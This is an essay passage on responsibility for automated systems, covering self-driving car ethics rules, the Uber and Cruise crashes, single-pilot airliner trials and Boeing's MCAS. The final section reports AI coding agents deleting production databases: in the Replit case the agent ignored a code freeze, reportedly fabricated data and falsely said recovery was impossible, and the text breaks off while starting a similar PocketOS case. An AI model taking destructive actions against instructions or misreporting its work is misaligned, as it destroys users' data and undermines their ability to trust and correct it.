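The rules on the number of victims are less clear. The Ethics Commission says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but that it must not "offset" victims against one another. It reasons that a general policy can be in everyone's interest if it lowers each person's risk equally before anyone knows who will be hurt, and compares this to vaccination. It still considers it wrong to deliberately kill one person to save several others. The members couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can't save them all.

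A general policy is difficult to separate from a choice about who is put at risk. A programmer may tell a car to minimise the expected number of injuries, but in some crashes a car following that instruction will steer towards one person to avoid three.

In 2021 Germany put some of these principles into its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics. This rules out favouring the young, as the players did, but the act leaves open whether a car may hit one person to save two. Kirchmair criticises this gap and argues that the state's duty to protect life supports minimising harm, potentially even by offsetting lives. Kirchmair also objects to leaving the decision to carmakers,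 and cites a Mercedes representative who said that the company's cars would put their owners' safety first.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by a European Commission expert group, treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. It requires that no category of road user be at greater risk from driverless cars than from conventional driving. The experts also want carmakers to reduce the risk to road users who suffer a disproportionate share of harm, for instance by making cars give cyclists more space, as long as total harm to other road users doesn't rise above its current level.

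Suppose human drivers seriously injure ten cyclists and two people in cars over the same 100 million passes. Passing at 1 metre would injure fewer people in both groups than human drivers do. Passing at 1.5 metres without waiting would injure fewer people overall but break the rule, because it would injure three people in cars instead of two. Waiting satisfies the rule and protects cyclists better than passing at 1 metre. The expert group applies its standard to a car model's whole record rather than to each manoeuvre, so a carmaker could still use the wider pass if it made passengers safer in other situations.

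In a real dilemma, the group considers the car's behaviour acceptable by default if it followed these principles throughout and nothing reasonable could have prevented the situation. This makes the moments before a crash more important than the final choice, as in the Waymo's collision with the girl in Santa Monica.

The group also suggests that cars be more cautious around young children, because their movements are less predictable. This is compatible with Germany's ban on weighing people by age, because a car that slows down outside a school protects children without steering toward an adult. A city can therefore act on the public's wish to protect children without writing their age into a crash rule.

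### Putting risk into the software

Engineers can build this kind of risk-sharing into the software that plans a car's path. For each possible path, the software estimates every road user's chance of being hit and how badly a collision would hurt them. It multiplies the two and adds up the results, perhaps giving extra weight to whoever faces the most risk. The car then takes the path with the lowest total.

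*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that existing planners estimate risk only from the car's perspective. A cyclist doesn't know that a car is about to move over for them, for example, and might brake or swerve in response. The researchers built a planner that can switch between the perspectives of different road users, and found that the estimated risks generally differed between them. The car drove more conservatively when other people would find its plans hard to predict. This seems sensible, although the software has to guess what other people expect and can guess wrong.

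Surveys have also moved towards everyday driving. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments* (2025) reports a survey about a self-driving golf cart that carries passengers through a shopping mall or airport at up to 9.5 mph. The researchers randomly assigned each person to imagine being a pedestrian or a passenger, then asked about nine encounters, including how safe different ways of passing would feel. Asking both groups about the same manoeuvre can reveal conflicts between them that a single average would hide. People's sense of safety isn't enough to judge a manoeuvre, though, because a cart can pass at a distance that feels comfortable but is too close to stop if a child turns round.

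## The Uber and Cruise crashes: who is responsible

Two crashes did the most to change the driverless car business. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman whom its software never identified as a pedestrian. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise taxi hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Neither crash involved a choice between victims. Prosecutors, regulators and philosophers have argued ever since about who should be held responsible for such harm.

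### Tempe, March 2018

A Volvo SUV hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if it made a mistake.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. Even with Uber's limits on its braking, the car could have stopped in less than half that distance. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her.

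| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Staying still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Staying still, then travelling along the next lane |
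| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The software used the labels to predict movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Herzberg's earlier positions would have shown that she was walking across the road, but the software discarded them whenever the label changed. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operator training covered jaywalkers.

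When the software finally predicted a collision, Uber's design delayed braking for one second. Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But nothing alerted the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. By then, hard braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before hitting Herzberg at 39 mph, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

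If the car had braked as hard as the system allowed from the moment it predicted the collision, the impact speed would have been under 20 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been going about 35 mph at impact. Removing the one-second pause would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed that limit, as it did after the crash.

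Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash, which suggests that they could have solved them before it.

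With the factory system off, Vasquez was the only safeguard left. According to the NTSB, her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she had been reading a work messaging program on another phone.

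*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. Vasquez would have had a clear view of Herzberg for 5.6 seconds, so she didn't need to respond instantly. But she did need to keep supervising a car that rarely required her to intervene, on a route she had already completed 73 times. Sustaining that kind of attention is as hard for a test operator as for a Tesla owner.

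Uber made the operators' job harder in the autumn of 2017, when it cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people and had no safety division.

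### Who was prosecuted

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight also contributed. But the NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and prosecutors treated the operator and the company very differently.

The local county attorney's office had once taken part in a safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, Yavapai's county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

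Vasquez was the only person prosecuted. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

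Both were right, I think, is how many readers will feel about this exchange, and the law had no good way to reflect it.

### San Francisco, October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing 5th Street against the signal and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators.

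The woman landed 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. Exponent calculated that braking after that moment could not have prevented contact. The taxi started braking only in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, which seems fair. But the taxi had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and its software did not account for a possible collision between them. A careful driver who saw someone standing in front of a moving car in the next lane might have slowed down.

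Cruise's software was responsible for what happened next. After a collision, it either stopped on the spot or pulled over, depending partly on where the impact was. Just before this impact, the lidar sensors it used to locate the impact could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the taxi, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

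The taxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The taxi finally stopped because one of its wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane may get hit from behind, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. Stopping in place unnecessarily blocks a lane until somebody checks the car, which is far less serious than maiming or killing someone by moving. After hitting a pedestrian, a car should therefore stay where it is unless it has strong evidence that moving is safe. The stop was too short for a remote worker to step in, so Cruise had to get this right in the design. Cruise recalled the software on 7 November 2023 because, in the words NHTSA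 quotes, it could make the car pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

### What Cruise told regulators

A Cruise engineer posted news of the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew about it before that morning's meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to Quinn Emanuel, the company planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections disrupted the video, and at the NHTSA meeting the presenter paused it at the moment of impact and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport agencies, and their officials asked about the dragging.

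NHTSA received the full video within hours, but the DMV did not get it for ten days. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out that the taxi had dragged the woman, although the agency asks for details of what happens after a crash. A paralegal had prepared the reports with little supervision. Journalists saw a clip that ended just before the taxi hit the woman.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news stories that left out the Nissan. It found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, and Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day, which is evidence against a planned cover-up. But the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, Cruise's main owner, and interviewed no regulators. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the report does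 not cover GM's internal discussions.

In a November 2024 deal with federal prosecutors that let it avoid trial, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports, and the California Public Utilities Commission had settled for $112,500.

These sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of what the company hadn't disclosed, and Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*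 (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A full account from Cruise the morning after the crash wouldn't have fixed the software, and the DMV might have suspended its permits anyway. But regulators depend on companies for most of what they know about a crash, so a company that leaves out the worst part gives them reason to doubt its other reports too.

### The responsibility gap

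The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them for it.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits an atrocity, its programmers may have warned that it could act unpredictably, and the officer who sent it didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is wrong because someone must be responsible for deaths in war. The same reasoning could apply if a driverless taxi crashes in a way its engineers didn't foresee and its passenger only entered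 an address.

Neither crash fits the description of a responsibility gap very well. Uber's engineers wrote the rule that delayed braking, and its managers removed the second operator. Cruise's engineers decided that the car should pull over after a side impact. The software's individual labeling mistakes were harder to predict, but engineers know that such mistakes happen and can design the car to cope with them. A gap seems more plausible when a single neural network controls the whole drive and does something that no engineer wrote a rule for and no test revealed, though even then the company chose to put a car it couldn't fully predict on a public road.

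Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries more that blame will fall on the wrong person than that it will disappear. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect its occupants. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

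The Tempe crash is close to a textbook case of scapegoating the operator. Arizona required a safety statement only from companies testing without a person in the car, so Uber didn't have to file one because Vasquez was there. But Vasquez wasn't simply a scapegoat, since watching television while supervising a two-tonne car is plainly dangerous. Her punishment is easier to defend than the failure to punish the people who designed her job.

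The Cruise car had nobody in the driver's seat to blame. The employees closest to the failed disclosures were the engineer who played the video and the paralegal who wrote the reports. Quinn Emanuel said the responsibility belonged mainly to senior lawyers and government affairs staff, whereas in a moral crumple zone the blame would have fallen on the engineer and the paralegal.

Several philosophers think existing ideas of responsibility are adequate for driverless cars. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), argues that a driverless car acts under the direction of people, much as an employee acts under a manager, so the people who set its goals, monitor it and can update it are responsible for what it does. This argument fits Waymo and Cruise well because they own their cars and control the software, but it fits privately owned cars less well because the owner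 decides when to use the car and the maker decides how it drives.

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggest that users of driverless cars could share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, since every user exposes other people to some risk. This would compensate victims without anyone having to prove that a particular passenger did wrong. Unless insurers could recover money from manufacturers, it would also weaken the manufacturers' incentive to prevent crashes.

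Compensation may not be enough for victims who want to see somebody punished. John Danaher calls this a retribution gap in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), and warns that it may lead people to look for scapegoats. Fining a company does little to satisfy the wish for punishment, especially when the fine is as small as Cruise's.

### Four legal answers

Lawmakers can decide in advance who must answer for a car's driving and who must pay, without settling the philosophical dispute. Britain, Germany, California and the US federal government have taken different approaches.

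| | Who answers for the driving | Who pays an injured person | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The company behind the authorised self-driving system | The car's insurer, which can then claim from whoever was at fault | Act passed; not yet fully in force |
| Germany | The car's keeper, its maker and a technical supervisor have separate duties | The keeper or the keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | In force since 2021 |
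| California | The company, which receives notices of traffic violations | Whoever is liable under ordinary injury law | Notices in use since July 2026 |
| US federal government | The maker, for defects in the vehicle | Left mainly to state law | No licensing law; bills proposed |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 breaks most clearly with the idea that whoever sits in the driver's seat is the driver. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives itself. A person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is on, but must take over when the system issues a valid request. A car with nobody in charge inside needs a licensed operator. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold or falsify safety information, and prosecutors can charge individual managers. Cruise's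 conduct would have been much more serious for its executives under such a law.

Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2026 the government published draft principles for judging this, which it will use to authorise vehicles and review their performance, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles*. The consultation closed in September, and the law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027. A 2018 law already makes insurers pay victims directly, but only for vehicles on an official list. The list was empty as of June 2026, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026).

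Under a much older rule in Germany, a car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes even if the keeper did nothing wrong, so a victim doesn't have to find a fault in the software. In 2021 the country extended its road traffic act to Level 4 vehicles and capped this liability at €10 million per crash for deaths and injuries. Each vehicle also needs a technical supervisor who can switch it off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it suggests. The supervisor sensibly doesn't have to watch constantly, but could become the new person to blame, as the nearest human, if one supervisor looks after too many cars.

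Victims can also sue the maker. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that explicitly cover software. The rules will let courts presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. That should help people injured by neural networks, whose mistakes even their designers struggle to explain.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must report to the DMV. The notice carries no fine of its own, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to Waymo. The DMV's power to restrict permits is a much stronger deterrent, as its order barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways showed. The notices will therefore be useful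 only if the DMV acts on patterns it finds in them.

In the US, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers, but a driverless car is both vehicle and driver. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary, before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require companies to prepare a safety case and would limit the states' power to set their own rules. Without a federal law, juries settle many questions of responsibility after a crash, as one in Miami did when it divided the blame for the Key Largo crash between Tesla and the car's driver.

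Even Britain's Act would probably not have protected Vasquez. Its immunity covers people in authorised vehicles, and an experimental car that needs a safety driver doesn't qualify. The NTSB addressed her situation more directly when it advised Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plan before testing began.

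## Airliners with one pilot: a regulator's test

Aviation regulators routinely require expert review in advance, as the NTSB wanted for test cars in Arizona. Between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow, the aircraft makers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to approve flights in which one pilot could leave the cockpit to rest during cruise. EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. In 2025 the researchers concluded that nobody could yet show that it would be as safe.

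### What the second pilot is for

An airliner's autopilot holds the aircraft's height, speed and heading and follows the route the pilots have entered. It can also land in thick fog if the runway has the right equipment. Pilots normally handle the take-off, although Airbus has demonstrated an automatic one. During cruise they mostly supervise, talk to air traffic control, monitor fuel and weather, and decide what to do when something goes wrong.

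One pilot flies while the other monitors. If the first sets the wrong altitude, the second may spot it. In an emergency, one can control the aircraft while the other works through a checklist, and if one collapses, the other can land.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from the 1980s on pilots who became incapacitated. There were 32 cases on charter and other on-demand flights, and 32 people died, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. Accident records may leave out lone pilots who felt ill but managed to land, so the real contrast could be smaller.

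Medical standards for airline pilots also depend on having two pilots in the cockpit. Mitchell and Evans explain the usual calculation in *Flight Safety and Medical Incapacitation Risk of Airline Pilots* (2004). A pilot with a 1 percent chance of sudden incapacitation in a year has about a one in a million chance in any hour. Suppose the aircraft needs a pilot's immediate attention for a tenth of the flight, and the second pilot fails to take over in one case out of 100. The risk of a crash is then one in a million × 1/10 × 1/100, or one in a billion per hour. With one pilot and no automatic backup, every incapacitation could end in a crash, so the risk would be 1,000 times as high.

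### One pilot in cruise, or one for the whole flight

Under the proposal from Airbus and Dassault, both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but during cruise one would fly alone for up to two and a half hours while the other slept. This extends an existing practice, since European guidance already lets a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies, with another 20 minutes to wake up properly.

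A more ambitious proposal would put a single pilot in charge of a large airliner from take-off to landing. Some small business jets already fly this way. But in September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew its permission for single-pilot flights in some Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with its conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later the FAA's administrator supported looking for another way to allow these flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

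The manufacturers argue that flying with one pilot in cruise would ease pilot shortages and give crews more rest, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. It could also save airlines money, because long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns. Fortune (2022) reported that Airbus was studying whether two pilots could safely replace three.

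Those benefits partly compete, because if airlines used the extra rest to fly further with fewer pilots, the pilots might end up no less tired. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expect airlines to pay for new equipment, procedures and training but gain nothing financially unless regulators also let crews work longer. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, says the aim is to stretch the limits on working hours.

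### How EASA's researchers tested the idea

They required an equivalent level of safety, meaning a new way of operating must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Whoever wants the change must prove this. The standard is much higher than the human benchmark for cars, because the comparison is with two trained and medically checked professionals rather than with every driver on the road.

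Airline crashes are too rare for the kind of statistical comparison Waymo makes with its mileage. The researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, instead worked through 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what a lone pilot would lack in each. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator trials.

Many of the problems they found come down to time.

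| | Time |
|---|---|
| Useful consciousness after a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet | 15 to 30 seconds |
| Average time for a pilot to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation | 90 seconds |
| Possible interval between cabin crew checks on a lone pilot | 15 minutes |
| Grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia | Up to 35 minutes |
| Average time between a healthy pilot's toilet breaks | Just over 2 hours |
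| Solo stretch in the proposal | Up to 2 hours 30 minutes |

A sleeping pilot may not wake and put on an oxygen mask within 15 seconds of a pressure loss. A lone pilot who urgently needs the toilet may have to leave the controls to a colleague who is still groggy from sleep. Cabin crew could miss a pilot's illness for 15 minutes, and many cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

Sensors could watch the pilot continuously, but the researchers found none that detected incapacitation as well as a colleague does. A colleague can notice sweating, odd inputs or a strange answer, and ask another question. Partial incapacitation, including severe fatigue, is harder to detect than a collapse and apparently much more common. Pilots in the survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would affect about one in 200 solo stretches of two and a half hours.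 This is only a rough guide because the survey didn't define partial incapacitation.

### Two simulator trials

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested the effects of sleep and solitude with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The crews arrived at 3 a.m. In three crews, the pilot flying had to wake the other pilot because an airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. These crews dealt with the fire about as quickly as the other two, in which the pilot who had slept had been awake for longer by then. But one of the three woken pilots didn't feel fit to help, so the pilot flying had to do everything alone.

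Five crews are too few to show that sleep inertia is harmless. Flying alone also made the pilots who stayed awake more tired and bored, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. This is a serious drawback for a proposal meant partly to reduce fatigue, and it is consistent with research on complacency among people who supervise reliable machines.

The other trial tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator and focused on decisions. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes one emergency in which a passenger's condition worsened in stages and another in which two hydraulic systems failed. In both, the captain was resting and the other pilot was flying alone.

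Five of the nine pilots didn't call the captain back until a doctor asked for an immediate diversion. Pilots said afterwards that they would worry about waking a captain without good reason, and a real flight would add pressure to reach the destination. Calling early gave the crew more time to plan together, and a pilot who hesitated out of politeness could lose that time.

In eight of the 18 simulated flights, the lone pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain, and in four of those the crew later chose a different airport. One pilot picked Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed it. Working alone may not have caused that mistake, since a captain in another crew also overlooked the closure at first. No crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout, so the trial can't show how many errors a normal crew would have made.

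The hydraulic failure was much more demanding. Three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload above 8 out of 10, and one accidentally switched off the autopilot, noticing only because an alarm sounded. Several pilots said the A350's automation made the failure manageable and that it would have been much harder in an older Airbus.

Returning captains were supposed to spend 15 minutes recovering from sleep before they touched anything or joined in decisions, but most broke this rule. They had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so they had little reason to be groggy, but a captain responsible for everyone aboard would probably find it just as hard to sit still in a real emergency. EASA can't count on a safeguard that requires captains to wait before helping.

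### "Cannot be demonstrated"

Rutten and colleagues concluded that safety equivalent to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated" for one pilot in cruise. They found no adequate replacement for a second pilot's cross-checks or ability to notice illness, and no clear solution to sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

The researchers didn't prove the proposal unsafe. They often couldn't judge whether the new systems would work, because the manufacturers hadn't given them the details. Airbus might have better answers than it has shared. But a regulator can't approve an aircraft based on equipment it hasn't examined, and the equivalence standard rightly makes the applicant responsible for supplying the evidence.

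Having only one pilot for the whole flight poses a more basic problem. If that pilot collapsed during take-off, the aircraft would have to detect this almost instantly and then either stop, or climb away, choose an airport and land. Rutten and colleagues point out that an aircraft able to do all this can fly itself. The pilot would mostly supervise, perhaps for hours, and then have to make a difficult decision with little warning.

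A second pilot on the ground could help, but having one for every flight would save little. A ground pilot who covered several flights might face two emergencies at once. The radio link would also become essential to safety, so the airline would have to protect it against failure and attack.

### What EASA did next

EASA had been scaling back its plans before the study was finished. In 2023 it ruled out single-pilot airliners by 2030 but was considering letting one pilot fly alone during cruise as early as 2027, according to Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*. In January 2025 it postponed its decision on smaller crews to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

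EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefits with two pilots aboard. Starting with two pilots is sensible because if a monitor wrongly indicates that one has fainted, the other can correct it, and EASA learns how often this happens. EASA will learn less from these flights about how pilots behave alone, so it would still need separate trials for that.

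None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) concerns smaller crews. However, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is working on requirements for AI in aviation and that developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne in September 2026.

Pilots' unions want to keep the two-pilot rule. The US union ALPA maintains in *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025) that the most important safety feature on any airline flight is "two well-trained and rested pilots". The European Cockpit Association welcomed EASA's findings but thinks the idea has stalled only for now, FLYER reports. The unions have jobs to protect, but the simulator trials support several of their objections.

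Airbus replies that new technology would let pilots organise their time in the cockpit better. Its plans include ways to detect drowsiness, simplify the controls and allow a safe toilet break, and the proposal would bar pilots with certain medical conditions or too little experience from flying alone. These measures address the right problems, but Rutten and colleagues report that medical examinations can't predict more than half of incapacitations.

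### When software takes the controls

Two pilots can't always save an aircraft from badly designed automation, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too steeply. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. Five seconds after the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

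Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew didn't know it existed. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, had encountered the same fault and switched off the motor that MCAS used.

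Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by the time of the second crash. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. So telling crews about the software was necessary but not enough. Boeing's redesigned version compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, pushes only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull back.

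An automatic landing in Colorado went much better. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Garmin's Autoland system in control after it switched itself on. Autoland chose an airport near Denver, announced its plans by radio, landed the plane and stopped it on the runway. Garmin called this the system's first complete use in a real emergency.

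Autoland's radio message reported an incapacitated pilot, but according to the operator both pilots were conscious and able to fly. The landing therefore shows that the system can bring an aircraft down safely, but not that it can judge a pilot's condition. One success is also too little evidence to estimate how often the system would fail.

Autoland and MCAS differ mainly in what happens when they take over by mistake. A pilot can switch off Autoland and carry on flying, so Autoland can reasonably act on an uncertain sign that something is wrong. MCAS could put a healthy aircraft into a dive near the ground, and the pilots had only seconds to work out why. Software with that much power needs agreement between independent sensors, and the crew needs an easy way to overrule it.

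An airliner with one pilot might need the software to take over even when the pilot resists, because a confused pilot can be as dangerous as an unconscious one. The software would then have to distinguish a pilot who is making a mistake from one who is correcting the software's mistake, as the Lion Air crew were doing when they pulled back against MCAS more than 20 times.

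## AI agents in office and software work

Mistakes in office work rarely kill anyone, and there is usually time to correct them. Companies have therefore let AI agents write software, answer customers and order stock with far less testing than EASA wants before a pilot may fly alone. The agents are fast and increasingly capable, but they can do a lot of damage before anyone checks their work.

### A deleted database

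In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. He first blogged about the project on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* quotes a post of 18 July in which he wrote that the agent had deleted the app's live production database the day before. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports.

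Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without permission. But the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. The agent could still delete the database, so the data were safe only if it followed the instruction every time. Lemkin complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

Lemkin also said that the agent had fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible, according to SFist (2025). But The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses changes to the database. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got the data back, Vanlightly reports.

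Press reports described this as a cover-up, partly because the agent also wrote that it had "panicked". But when a language model explains its own behaviour, it generates a plausible answer that may have little to do with the actual cause. The agent's claim about recovery may have been a wrong guess, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said it hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. The claim could still have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that Replit could restore.

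Masad apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Replit began automatically separating the database an agent works on from the live one, made it easier to restore a project, and started building a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. All three measures help even if the model fails to follow an instruction.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

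Nine months later, a much better model did something similar. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

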